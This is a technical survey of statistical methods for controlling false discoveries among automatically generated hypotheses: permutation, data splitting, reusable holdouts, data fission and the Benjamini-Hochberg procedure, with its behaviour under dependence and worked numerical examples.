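Van Leeuwen and Ukkonen object that shuffling the outcome often gives too weak a null hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the members of each group are a random subset of the data. But a search describes groups by conditions such as age or occupation, and people who share these resemble each other in many ways. They argue that groups with unusual outcomes are therefore very likely to exist in almost any realistic dataset, and that many will be statistically significant. These results need not be false positives,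 but many of the groups may be by-products of a real effect.

### When one randomisation cannot serve every hypothesis

Webb raises a more serious difficulty, which is that no single null dataset can test both conditions in a rule such as {pregnant, data miner} → oedema. Testing whether being a data miner adds anything requires a randomisation that breaks its link with oedema but preserves the link between pregnancy and oedema. Testing whether pregnancy adds anything requires one that breaks the pregnancy link but preserves any link between data mining and oedema.

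Shuffling the oedema column breaks both links, so the null datasets contain no effect of pregnancy. The real rule still includes that effect and will tend to score higher than rules from the null datasets, even though data mining is irrelevant. To test this one rule, the analyst could instead shuffle the data-miner labels among the pregnant people only. In the example of 200 people, the equivalent calculation, Fisher's exact test, gave a p-value of 0.35. But every rule would need its own restricted shuffle, so the analyst could no longer rerun the whole search on one null dataset.

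When some effects are real, the minimum-p method still controls the FWER if the tests satisfy subset pivotality, which means that the p-values of the true null hypotheses have the same joint distribution whether or not the other null hypotheses are true. Suppose a study compares the activity of 1,000 genes in patients and healthy people, and 900 of the genes are jointly unrelated to the disease. Shuffling the patient and healthy labels gives the right null distribution for those 900 whether or not the other 100 are related to it, because each test uses only its own gene and the labels. Subset pivotality fails for the data-miner rule if the analyst scores the rule by its association with oedema, because that score depends on whether the effect of pregnancy is real.

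The theorem of Hanhijärvi and colleagues relies on a similar assumption. Its proof treats the false patterns in the output from the real data as if they came from a completely null dataset, and assumes that the real patterns do not affect the false patterns' p-values. Passing the minP check does not establish this assumption, because the check uses only null datasets.

Iterative randomisation, which Hämäläinen and Webb describe, partly solves this problem. It starts from swap randomisation, finds the most significant set of items and then requires later null datasets to reproduce that set's frequency. It repeats these steps until no significant sets remain. By-products of an effect should stop looking significant once the null datasets contain that effect. Producing such datasets exactly is computationally very hard, so in practice they match the required frequencies only approximately.

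### How many null datasets are enough

With R null datasets, the smallest possible p-value is 1 / (R + 1). If the analyst compares the best real result with the best result from each null dataset, 19 null datasets are enough to reach 0.05, because the comparison already covers the whole search. Using more null datasets would make the p-value vary less from one set of random shuffles to another.

Far more null datasets are necessary if each hypothesis gets its own p-value from its own null scores and the analyst corrects for multiplicity afterwards. With m tests and a target FDR of α, the BH cut-off for a single discovery is α/m. A lone real effect can therefore pass only if

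1 / (R + 1) ≤ α / m, which means R + 1 ≥ m / α.

For 1,000 tests and α = 0.05, R + 1 must be at least 20,000. R + 1 can be smaller when there are more real effects, because the cut-off for k discoveries is kα/m, so R + 1 only needs to be at least m/(kα). If 100 hypotheses all have the smallest possible p-value, R + 1 = 200 is enough.

*Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces* (Perets and Mannor, 2026) cites a guideline of about 10,000 null draws per hypothesis for the same 1,000 tests. A null draw is one score generated under the null hypothesis. By the formula above, 10,000 draws would allow two discoveries together but never one alone.

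If all the tests have the same null distribution, they can share one set of null draws. Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, proved that BH with p-values computed from n shared draws has an FDR of exactly αm₀/m whenever α(n + 1)/m is a whole number, where m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true. The proof requires the null draws and the scores of the true null hypotheses to be interchangeable. For 1,000 tests at α = 0.05, the smallest suitable n is 19,999 draws in total, rather than for each test.

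Mary and Roquain also show that far fewer draws are enough when many effects are detectable. In some of their simulations, five or ten draws gave nearly as much power as knowing the null distribution exactly. This does not hold when few effects are detectable. They prove that when n is much smaller than m, no procedure using only the scores and the null draws can in general both control the FDR and match the power of knowing the null distribution exactly.

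### Pooling null scores across tests

Sometimes the data allow only a limited number of distinct null datasets. Zhu, Barber and Ignatiadis (2026), in *A Local False Discovery Rate Framework for Compound p-values*, analyse an experiment with 20,989 genes, three control samples and nine treated ones. There are only C(12, 3) = 220 ways to choose which samples to call controls, so no gene can have a p-value below 1/220, or about 0.0045. At an FDR level of 0.01, BH could not reject any gene unless at least 9,541 genes had that minimum p-value.

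Pooling compares each gene's score with the null scores of all the genes. With B arrangements of the labels, this lowers the smallest possible p-value from 1/B to 1/(mB), here about 0.0000002. Zhu and colleagues used a procedure related to BH but stricter, designed to limit the probability that the weakest discovery is false. At a level of 0.01, it found no genes with the separate p-values and 1,222 with the pooled ones. The gain was much smaller in their study of exam results around admission cut-offs at Romanian schools. There, even at the lenient level of 0.2, pooling across 345 comparisons raised the number of discoveries only from zero to five.

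Pooled p-values are valid only on average across the tests, and statisticians call p-values with this weaker property compound p-values. Suppose that none of 1,000 tests has a real effect. Ten of them have erratic scores that exceed 3 by chance 5% of the time, while the other 990 exceed 3 only 0.05% of the time. The average rate is about 0.1%, so any test with a score of 3 gets a pooled p-value of about 0.001. The correct p-value for the ten erratic tests is 0.05, and those ten produce about half of all the chance scores above 3.

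Barber and Samworth (2025), in *False discovery rate control with compound p-values*, worked out how much this can raise the FDR when the analyst applies BH. If the tests are independent, the FDR is at most 1.93α, and they found a case in which it reaches 7α/6. An analyst who needs to guarantee an FDR of at most 5% can then run BH at 0.05/1.93, or about 0.026. Ignatiadis and Roquain (2026), in *Empirical Bayes prepivoting under group invariance*, describe a common compromise, which is to run BH at α and treat 1.93α as an unlikely worst case.

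Dependence between tests can raise the FDR much more. BH with ordinary p-values still controls the FDR under a standard form of positive dependence, but with compound p-values the FDR can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tests. For 1,000 tests at α = 0.05, Barber and Samworth's result implies that some positively dependent cases have an FDR of at least 14%. Generated hypotheses about one dataset usually overlap, so the bound for independent tests rarely applies to them. Zhu and colleagues also require independence for their finite-sample guarantees, and they note that gene measurements are often correlated.

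### Working with very few null draws

Perets and Mannor replace the p-value with the number of null draws that reach the observed score. With six draws, they assume that every count from 0 to 6 is equally likely for a true null hypothesis, while low counts are more likely for a real effect. They estimate the share of hypotheses that describe real effects, then calculate the probability that each null hypothesis is true given its count. Their simpler decision rule rejects hypotheses in increasing order of this probability, as long as the average probability among those rejected stays below the target FDR. The calculation can also use information from related hypotheses, such as neighbouring locations on a map.

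One of their tests used AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a judge compares language models' answers with those of a fixed baseline model. For each of 805 prompts, they tested whether the prompt separates good models from bad ones, using the results of six models as the null draws. With six draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/7, so BH cannot reject any hypothesis at the usual levels. Their two decision rules selected 167 and 168 prompts, and about 4% of the selections were false according to the majority result of six other models. That majority is only a rough substitute for the truth, because a prompt could favour most models for reasons unrelated to their quality.

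A method of this kind relies on its estimate of how many hypotheses describe real effects. Suppose a hypothesis that describes a real effect gets a count of zero out of six 80% of the time, while one that describes no real effect does so one time in seven. Among the hypotheses with a count of zero, about 4% describe no real effect if 80% of all the hypotheses tested describe real ones, but about 95% describe no real effect if 1% of all the hypotheses do.

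## Testing the generated hypotheses on data held back from the search

An analyst who browsed charts and followed hunches cannot repeat the search on a thousand null datasets. Holding back part of the data works for any search, even one that nobody could describe exactly:

1. Divide the records at random into a search set and a held-back set.
2. Look for hypotheses in the search set by any means.
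3. Freeze a list of k hypotheses, with the direction of each effect and the test for it.
4. Run those k tests on the held-back set and correct for k tests.

The list of k hypotheses depends only on the search set. If the held-back records are independent of that set, they test the hypotheses as fairly as if someone had written the list before collecting any data. Each true null hypothesis has at most an α/k chance of being rejected at the Bonferroni threshold of α/k, so the chance of rejecting any of them is at most k × α/k = α. This bound does not depend on how many hypotheses the search considered.

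Suppose a program screens 100,000 hypotheses, none of which describes a real effect, and keeps those with a p-value of 0.001 or less in the search set. About 100 pass by chance. The threshold on the held-back set is then 0.05/100 = 0.0005, and the expected number of false discoveries is 100 × 0.0005 = 0.05.

Neufeld and colleagues point out that the analyst can use ordinary tests and software for the last step, and that the guarantee holds for whichever hypothesis the search selects. A short list also allows more powerful corrections. Holm's correction, like BH, needs all the p-values before it can set its thresholds. Webb considers this infeasible in a search through a huge space of rules, but it is easy for k tests.

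Holding data back reduces the power of the final test. For example, a rule might cover 400 of 2,000 records, with 60% of them in a class that makes up half the data. Its p-value would be about 0.00001 on all the records, but about 0.002 on half of them. Neufeld and colleagues simulated splits that gave 50%, 75% or 90% of the records to the search. Larger search sets led to better hypotheses but left less data to test them, so the confidence intervals were wider. A related method, data carving, also uses in the final test any evidence in the search set that was not used up in selecting the hypothesis, but it only works if the selection procedure is simple enough to analyse mathematically.

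### What breaks the split

The search set and the held-out set must be independent. Suppose 1,000 patients have two nearly identical records each, and the analyst splits the 2,000 records at random. About half of the patients will have one record in each set, and a chance pattern among them will tend to appear in both. To avoid this, the analyst can assign both of a patient's records to the same set and then treat each patient as a single unit in the test. The same applies to records grouped by family or school, and to repeated measurements. When every record depends on its neighbours, as in a time series, it may not be possible to split the data into independent sets.

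Revising a hypothesis after it fails on the held-back data and then testing it there again also breaks the split, because the new version depends on that data. Trying several random splits has a similar effect. *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* (2018) notes that an analyst may do this to check whether the results are stable, but that choosing one split to report is another round of selection. Shared datasets pose a practical problem too. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) observes that everyone who uses the data has to agree on the partition. For example, a team cannot hold back half of a public health survey if its hypotheses came from papers that analysed the whole survey.

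Webb describes a subtler problem that arises when an analyst searches half of a random dataset and selects the rules with the strongest negative associations. Webb argues that these rules are then more likely than usual to show positive associations in the other half, because more of the records that contain both sides of a rule happened to land there.

This argument holds only if something links the two halves, such as a total the analyst already knows. If two items occur together in 2,600 records overall and in 1,200 records in the search half, they must occur together in 1,400 records in the held-back half. An analyst who selects rules using the overall and search-half counts has in effect looked at the held-back data. But if the records are independent draws and the analyst has seen only the search half, a shortfall in that half gives no information about the other.

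In Webb's experiments on real data, three rules passed the held-back test although they had not improved on simpler rules in either the search half or the full data. This could be chance, since each of the 50 searches allowed a 5% risk of error. Testing only rules that improve on simpler ones in the search half excludes such cases.

Some data cannot be split. If a study has one measurement for each of 100 candidates and the search picks candidate 4, the held-back set contains no measurement of candidate 4. Splitting also fails for the cell clusters described earlier, because the analyst would have to assign the held-back cells to clusters by their gene activity, which would again select on the measurements under test.

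Ancell, Witten and Kessler (2025), in *Post-selection inference with a single realization of a network*, consider an analyst who finds communities in a network and asks whether ties are really denser within them than between them. Dividing the network's members into two sets does not help here either, because the question concerns communities that span the whole network.

### Webb's experiments

Webb compared splitting the data with whole-search correction, which uses all the data and applies a Bonferroni correction for every possible rule. The first experiment used 100 datasets of noise, each with 10,000 records and 100 unrelated yes-or-no variables. Each search could return up to 1,000 rules. Three searches made no correction for multiple testing, including one that required every rule to pass Fisher's test at the 0.05 level. All three returned 1,000 rules on every dataset, for a total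 of 300,000 false rules. Whole-search correction and splitting the data found none on any dataset.

If the FWER were exactly 5%, the chance of no false discoveries in 100 datasets would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, so the true error rates were probably well below the limit. Webb explains that both corrections allow for the worst possible relationship between the tests, but many of these tests nearly duplicate each other.

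A second experiment used data with 20 variables and 40 planted true rules of varying strength. Both methods found the 32 strongest rules in every dataset, and neither made a false discovery. Whole-search correction also found the eight weakest every time. The split never found them because stronger-looking rules had filled the list of 1,000 candidates, so those eight were never tested on the held-back data.

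Webb then ran 50 searches on ten real datasets, allowing one to five items on the left side of a rule. Correcting for the whole search yielded 16,238 discoveries, and splitting the data missed 2,554 of them. Of these, 2,021 were not found in the search half, mainly because the rules were too rare there to meet the minimum support. The other 533 reached the held-back half but failed the test.

The split nevertheless made more discoveries overall, 20,911 in Webb's results, of which whole-search correction missed 7,227. Most of this advantage comes from a single dataset of clicks on a shopping website. Without it the totals are almost level, at 13,425 for the split and 13,138 for whole-search correction. The size of the search space accounts for much of the variation, as these results for rules with up to five items on the left suggest:

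| Dataset | Possible rules | Discoveries, whole-search correction | Discoveries, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle | 2.28 × 10⁶ | 964 | 929 |
| Letter recognition | 2.27 × 10⁸ | 975 | 1,005 |
| Website clicks | 1.23 × 10¹⁴ | 594 | 1,780 |
| Retail baskets | 1.66 × 10²³ | 51 | 101 |

Webb cautions that the comparison depends partly on the minimum support. A lower minimum would have let whole-search correction find more rules without losing any. It could have made splitting the data less effective, because more candidates would have required a stricter correction.

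### Direct correction, permutation and splitting compared

Liu and colleagues added permutation to the comparison and judged splitting less favourably. For each setting, they generated 100 datasets with a planted rule that covered 400 of the 2,000 records, and counted how often each method found the rule. For the direct correction, they used Bonferroni's method to adjust for the number of rules tested. For the permutation method, they set the threshold using the smallest p-value from each of 1,000 shuffled copies of the data.

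When the FWER target was 5% and 60% of the records the rule covered belonged to its class, permutation found the rule in almost every dataset. Direct correction found it in 44 of the 100, and the split did worse than either. The rule's p-value on all the data is the 0.00001 calculated above, so a modest change in the threshold can determine whether it passes. Permutation allows a looser threshold because it accounts for the overlap between rules. In a German credit dataset with 13,064 rules, the direct threshold was 0.0000038 and the permutation threshold was 0.000018, equivalent to a Bonferroni correction for about 2,700 tests.

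When Liu and colleagues controlled the FDR instead, permutation and direct correction had nearly the same power, and the split still had the lowest. Here, their permutation method recalculates each p-value from the pooled null p-values and then applies BH with the full number of tests. Fisher's test already gives accurate p-values, so both methods apply BH to similar p-values, and neither gains from the overlap.

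In one setting, permutation also produced a false positive in half of the datasets. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the way a planted rule distorts the rest of the data. Splitting the data kept the error rate low in the same setting, perhaps because the weak associations created by the distortion rarely pass two tests, each on half the data.

Results on real data depended on how strong the patterns were. In a census dataset and a mushroom dataset, over 80% of the rules had p-values below 10⁻¹², and all three methods reported similar numbers of rules. In a thyroid dataset, over 30% of the rules had p-values between 0.000001 and 0.01. Permutation accepted about half of these, while the other two methods accepted none.

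Liu and colleagues recommend against splitting the data, but their search spaces were far smaller than most of Webb's. They counted only patterns above a minimum coverage, which is a safe filter when all the rules predict the class. Their direct correction therefore had to allow for thousands of rules, while Webb's had to allow for up to 10²³.

### The reusable holdout

An ordinary held-back set can test only one frozen list. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how an analyst can return to the same set repeatedly, choosing each new question after seeing the earlier answers. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the held-back set. The analyst can use the search set freely. A question must be about an average of values between 0 and 1, such as the share of records that a classifier labels correctly.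 For each question, Thresholdout does the following:

1. It calculates the average on the search set and on the held-back set.
2. It compares the difference between them with a threshold, such as 0.04, to which it has added random noise.
3. If the difference is within the threshold, it returns the search-set average. The analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If the difference is larger, it returns the held-back average plus fresh noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
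5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise gives the algorithm differential privacy, which means changing any one record barely changes the probability of any answer. The analyst therefore learns little about the quirks of the held-back records and cannot tailor later questions to them.

Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the danger of reusing held-back data with 10,000 noise variables and random labels. They used 10,000 records for the search and held back another 10,000. An analyst keeps the variables whose correlation with the label has the same sign in both sets and exceeds one standard deviation in absolute value in each. Each variable has a 2 × 0.159² chance of passing, so about 500 survive. The analyst then combines 500 of them into a classifier and measures its accuracy on the same held-back set.

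The classifier appeared to be right over 63% of the time on the held-back data, although the labels were random and its true accuracy was 50%. Each surviving variable had a chance correlation of about 0.015 with the held-back labels, and combining 500 such variables was enough to produce that figure. When the analyst ran the same checks through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 percentage points of 50%. In a second experiment, where 20 of the variables were weakly related to the labels, the analyst could still build a good classifier using Thresholdout.

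These experiments used looser settings than the proof requires, so they show that the method can work at this scale but carry no guarantee. The proven version needs far more data. To answer 1,000 questions to within 0.1 of the truth, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten, the theorem requires about 17 million held-back records. A fresh batch of data for each question would take about 530 records by a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality), or 530,000 in total. Reusing the same held-back data takes fewer records only beyond roughly 30,000 questions.

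Later work found the same weakness in related methods that add noise to their answers. In theory, the amount of data these methods need grows with the square root of the number of analyses, whereas using a fresh batch for each analysis needs data in direct proportion to that number. But *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) reports that even optimised bounds need extremely large samples before they improve on splitting the data, partly because the bounds must hold against an analyst who is trying to overfit. *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (2019) gives a proof that greatly reduces the required sample size.

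Thresholdout's second limit is its budget for questions that expose overfitting. It can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with the size of the held-back set, but only if the number that expose overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size. An indiscriminate hypothesis generator could use up the budget quickly. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) makes this criticism and proposes returning only yes-or-no answers.

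Yes-or-no answers reveal so little about the held-back data that the analyst can correct for them by counting the hypotheses they could lead to. Suppose a program submits ten hypotheses in turn, choosing each by a fixed rule from the earlier answers. It has one possible first hypothesis, two possible second ones, four possible third ones and so on, or 1,023 in all. A Bonferroni correction for 1,023 tests therefore covers every hypothesis the program could have submitted. Dwork and colleagues use a similar argument for a second algorithm, which limits the number of failed checks to keep the count small.

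According to *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026), the best method depends largely on the number of rounds, which is the length of the chain of analyses that build on earlier results. Splitting the data and the reusable holdout suit analyses with few rounds.

### Splitting the information within each record

Data fission divides the information in each record instead of dividing the records. *Data fission* (Leiner, Duan and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a single measurement X from a normal distribution with known variance. The analyst generates independent normal noise Z with mean zero and the same variance, searches for hypotheses using X + Z, and tests them using X − Z. These two quantities are jointly normal and their covariance is Var(X) − Var(Z) = 0, so they are independent. Both contain information about the mean of X.

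This method works even when each candidate has only one measurement, and it keeps rare but influential records in both stages. In *Splitting strategies for post-selection inference*, Rasines and Young (2021) found that a related method had more power than ordinary splitting for both selecting variables and testing them.

An analyst can also split a network into two copies, one to search for hypotheses and one to test them. If each tie is a count of messages that follows a Poisson distribution, the analyst can assign each message at random to one of the copies, and the copies will be independent. For ties that are either present or absent, Ancell and colleagues create the search copy by flipping each tie with a fixed probability. The original network depends on this copy, so the final test has to account for the dependence.

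This method has the weakness that the analyst must know the distribution of X, whereas ordinary splitting requires only independent records. If the true variance of X is 4 but the analyst assumes it is 1 and so uses noise Z with variance 1, X + Z and X − Z have a correlation of 0.6, and chance patterns carry over from the search to the test.

### Choosing a method

If the hypotheses in the search space can be counted, comparing their number with the length of the candidate list helps in choosing between a split and a whole-search correction. With 100 candidates, the p-value threshold for each on the held-out half is 0.0005. An effect that just reaches this threshold would have a p-value of about 0.0000016 on the full dataset, which passes a whole-search correction for up to about 30,000 hypotheses. The split has more power only if the search space is larger than that. With 10,000 candidates,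 the break-even point rises to about 240 million hypotheses. These figures assume a one-sided test, an even split and an effect that reaches the candidate list, so they somewhat favour the split.

Splitting the data is less suitable for small samples, especially when the patterns are rare. If half of all records belong to the class of interest, a pattern that covers ten records can have a p-value as low as about 0.002. In half the data, the same pattern would cover about five records, and its p-value could not fall below about 0.06. Permutation is the better choice here if a program can repeat the search, although it needs the most computing of the three methods.

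Running time can decide whether to use permutation on larger datasets. In Liu and colleagues' tests, permutation took up to tens of times as long as direct correction, even though they mined the patterns only once and reused many of the calculations. Splitting took several times as long as direct correction. Permutation is worth the extra time when the aim is to control the FWER, the hypotheses overlap heavily, and many p-values lie just above the Bonferroni threshold. For FDR control over a set of hypotheses that can be counted, direct correction gives nearly the same results with much less computing. When nobody can count the hypotheses or rerun the search, splitting is the only one of the three methods available, and the analyst has to set aside the held-back data before the search begins.

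## Choosing the cut-off that bounds the false discovery rate

Once the p-values are valid, the analyst needs a rule for turning them into a list of discoveries. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) is the most widely used rule for controlling the FDR, according to *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data*. Given m p-values and a target FDR of α, it has three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and label them p(1), p(2), …, p(m).
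2. Find the largest k for which p(k) ≤ kα/m.
3. Reject the null hypotheses with the k smallest p-values. If no k qualifies, reject none.

If a program proposes ten hypotheses and tests them on held-back data with α = 0.05, the BH thresholds rise in steps of 0.05/10 = 0.005. The table also shows the thresholds for Holm's correction, which controls the FWER.

| Rank k | P-value | BH threshold, kα/m | At or below it? | Holm threshold, α/(m − k + 1) |
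|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | yes | 0.0050 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes | 0.0056 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | no | 0.0063 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | yes | 0.0071 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | yes | 0.0083 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.030 | no | 0.0100 |
| 7 | 0.18 | 0.035 | no | 0.0125 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.040 | no | 0.0167 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.045 | no | 0.0250 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.050 | no | 0.0500 |

The largest qualifying rank is 5, so BH rejects the first five null hypotheses. These include the third, even though its p-value of 0.016 is above its own threshold of 0.015.

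The third hypothesis is included among the discoveries because each threshold applies to the whole list down to that rank. A cut-off of 0.024 gives five discoveries. If all ten null hypotheses were true, the expected number of p-values at or below 0.024 would be 0.24, which is 4.8% of five and meets the 5% target. A cut-off of 0.016 gives three discoveries, with 0.16 expected by chance, which is 5.3% of three and exceeds the target.

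Bonferroni's correction compares every p-value with 0.05/10 = 0.005 and rejects two null hypotheses. Holm's correction also rejects two, because it stops at the third p-value, which exceeds its threshold of 0.0063.

### Why BH bounds the FDR

*Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (Wang, 2022) collects short proofs for BH and related procedures. One simple argument is to calculate how much a single true null hypothesis adds, on average, to the false discovery proportion, assuming that its p-value is independent of the others and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

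1. Replace this p-value with 0, run BH and let r be the number of rejections. This number depends only on the other p-values.
2. Restore the real p-value. If it is at most rα/m, BH rejects the hypothesis and again makes exactly r rejections. If it is larger, BH does not reject the hypothesis.
3. The probability of a false rejection here is therefore rα/m.
4. A false rejection adds 1/r to the false discovery proportion, because it is one of r discoveries.
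5. The average contribution is (rα/m) × (1/r) = α/m.

Adding this up over the m₀ true null hypotheses gives an FDR of αm₀/m, which is at most α.

In the worked example, BH has r = 5 when the fifth p-value is set to 0. If the fifth null hypothesis is true, BH rejects it with probability 0.025 and the error adds 1/5 to the false discovery proportion, so the average contribution is 0.005. Setting the sixth p-value to 0 instead gives r = 6. If the sixth null hypothesis is true, BH rejects it with probability 0.03 and the error adds 1/6, so the average contribution is again 0.005. The contributions are equal because a larger r raises the probability of a false rejection by the same factor that it reduces each rejection's share of the list.

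The false discovery rate is exactly αm₀/m when the p-values of true null hypotheses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Tests such as Fisher's exact test can produce only certain p-values and are slightly conservative, so for them αm₀/m is an upper limit.

### Estimating the share of true null hypotheses

If only six of the ten null hypotheses are true, BH at 0.05 has an FDR of at most 3%. An analyst who knew this could run BH at 0.05/0.6 = 0.083 and still meet the 5% target. John Storey's estimator gets the missing share from the large p-values, most of which come from true null hypotheses. For a chosen λ between 0 and 1, the estimated share is

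(1 + number of p-values above λ) / (m × (1 − λ)).

The denominator is the expected number of p-values above λ if every null hypothesis were true. The added 1 keeps the estimate from being zero and is used in the proof that the method controls the FDR for independent tests.

With λ = 0.5, two of the ten p-values exceed λ, so the estimate is (1 + 2) / (10 × 0.5) = 0.6. The thresholds become k × 0.05 / (10 × 0.6), or k × 0.0083. The sixth p-value, 0.031, is below its threshold of 0.050. The seventh, 0.18, is above its threshold of 0.058, and the last three are also above theirs, so the analyst now has six discoveries.

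Software usually reports the result as adjusted p-values. The BH-adjusted p-value of a hypothesis is the smallest α at which BH would reject it. It equals the smallest value of m × p(k)/k among the hypothesis's own rank and all later ranks. Multiplying it by Storey's estimate gives the q-value, although many papers also use "q-value" for the BH-adjusted p-value.

| Rank k | P-value | m × p(k)/k | BH-adjusted p-value | Q-value |
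|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.053 | 0.045 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.029 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 0.18 | 0.257 | 0.257 | 0.154 |

A q-value of 0.031 for the sixth hypothesis describes the whole list of six, and the five stronger findings help keep the value low. It therefore does not mean that the sixth null hypothesis has a 3.1% chance of being true.

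### When the tests depend on one another

Generated tests usually share records and variables, so their p-values are rarely independent. In an extreme case, a program writes the same hypothesis in 1,000 ways, and all the p-values are equal. If the null hypothesis is true, BH at 0.05 rejects all 1,000 versions when the shared p-value is at most 0.05 and none otherwise, so the FDR is still 5%.

Storey's estimator fails in this case, giving the procedure an FDR of 50%. Whenever the shared p-value is below 0.5, no p-value exceeds λ, so the estimated share of true null hypotheses is 1/500. This makes the thresholds 500 times looser, and the procedure rejects every hypothesis.

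BH still controls the false discovery rate under positive regression dependence. Roughly, the other p-values must not tend to fall as the p-value of a true null hypothesis rises. Formally, call a set of p-value lists increasing if raising any p-value in a list never takes the list out of the set. For every true null hypothesis i and every increasing set D, the probability that the list of p-values is in D, given that pᵢ = t, must not fall as t rises.

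Such dependence is harmless because when a true null hypothesis happens to get a small p-value, the other p-values tend to be small too. The list of discoveries is then longer, so the false discovery makes up a smaller share of it.

The condition is easiest to check when the statistics are normally distributed and the tests are one-sided, meaning each looks for an effect in one direction only. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, notes that it then holds if no true null's statistic is negatively correlated with any other statistic. A search that tests both "more common among smokers" and "more common among non-smokers" violates this, because one p-value is small exactly when the other is large. Shang and Guo (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure*, say the condition is much harder to verify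 for two-sided tests.

The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure needs no such condition. It runs BH at α divided by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, a sum that is roughly ln m + 0.58. For ten tests the sum is 2.93, so the thresholds are k × 0.05 / (10 × 2.93), or k × 0.0017. The first p-value, 0.0005, is below its threshold. The second, 0.004, is above its threshold of 0.0034, and all the later ones exceed theirs by more, so the procedure makes one discovery, compared with five for BH.

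That is also fewer than Bonferroni's two, even though Bonferroni's correction controls the FDR under any dependence too. A Benjamini-Yekutieli threshold is looser than Bonferroni's only when k exceeds the sum. The procedure therefore has to make at least three discoveries to improve on Bonferroni's correction with ten tests, eight with 1,000 tests and 15 with a million. An analyst who expects only a few discoveries and wants a guarantee that holds under any dependence should use Holm's correction.

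### How far BH can exceed its level

The Benjamini-Yekutieli factor bounds the false discovery rate under any form of dependence between the tests, even a contrived one. Statisticians long believed that BH needed no correction for two-sided tests with normally distributed statistics, however the statistics were correlated, and simulations had supported this for twenty years.

*The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) disproves a conjecture by giving a case in which the procedure lets the false discovery rate (FDR) exceed its target level, α. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro found the proof in about 90 minutes after Dobriban asked it to prove or disprove the conjecture. In the counterexample, 96% of the null hypotheses are true, and a single random factor pushes the test statistics of the true nulls in one direction and those of the real effects in the other. At α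 = 0.01, the FDR exceeds 0.0104 once the number of tests is large enough.

Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, traced the excess to rare values of the factor. In simulations with 20,000 tests, 94% of factor values contributed 0.0078 to the FDR, less than their proportional share of 0.0090. The other 6% contributed 0.0024, about four times their share. At those values, the true nulls move away from zero and the real effects move towards it, so most of the discoveries are false.

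Lei showed that the excess can be larger, and that it occurs at every α between 0 and 1. For each target, some set of correlated tests has an FDR at or arbitrarily close to these values:

| Target FDR | Two-sided tests | One-sided tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.018 |
| 0.05 | 0.063 | 0.081 |
| 0.10 | 0.121 | 0.152 |
| 0.20 | 0.231 | 0.280 |

The ratio of the FDR to its target grows without limit as the target shrinks, so no fixed multiple of α can serve as a bound. Lowering α does still work. Wei (2026), in *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*, proved that for any number of two-sided tests, and any correlations between the normally distributed statistics of the true nulls,

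FDR ≤ u × (1 + ln(1/u)), where u = e × α × m₀/m and u is less than 1.

Here e is about 2.718. At α = 0.05 with nearly all null hypotheses true, the bound is 41%, so the worst case is between 6.3% and 41%. To guarantee a false discovery rate of at most 5% from this formula, the analyst would have to run BH at about 0.0032. The Benjamini-Yekutieli level is stricter than that only for more than about three million tests, so Wei's bound has no practical advantage for smaller searches.

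Shang and Guo obtained another bound that does not grow with the number of tests. It requires the correlation between tests to weaken as they get further apart in some order, as it might along a chromosome. Automatically generated hypotheses seldom have such an order.

It is unclear whether the harmful patterns occur in practice. Sun points out that in gene studies, they would require the signs of the real effects to line up with groups of genes that vary together. Simulations usually place the real effects at random, which rules out this alignment, so their reassuring results are little evidence about whether it occurs in real data.

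### What a 5% average can hide

A more common problem is that the false discovery proportion varies greatly between analyses. *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations* reports tests on about 610,000 simulated and real datasets of DNA methylation, a chemical marking of genes, in which every null hypothesis was true. The correction worked as intended, with no findings in more than 95% of cases. But in some of the rest, the analysis falsely reported as many as 20% of all features as findings.

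The average number of false discoveries need not be small either. In the example of 1,000 identical tests, an analyst gets either none or 1,000, for an average of 50. A list of 1,000 false discoveries raises the FDR no more than a list of one, because the false proportion is 100% in both.

Sun examined the more usual case in which some effects are real. In each of 1,000 datasets, Sun compared two random groups of five liver samples across 10,000 genes, so the noise had the correlations of real gene measurements. Sun then added effects to 10% of the genes and ran BH at α = 0.10. The average false discovery proportion was 8.0%, below the 10% target. When Sun sorted the datasets by this proportion and divided them into fifths, the average within each fifth was 1.5%, 1.9%, 3.2%, 6.2% and 27.1%.

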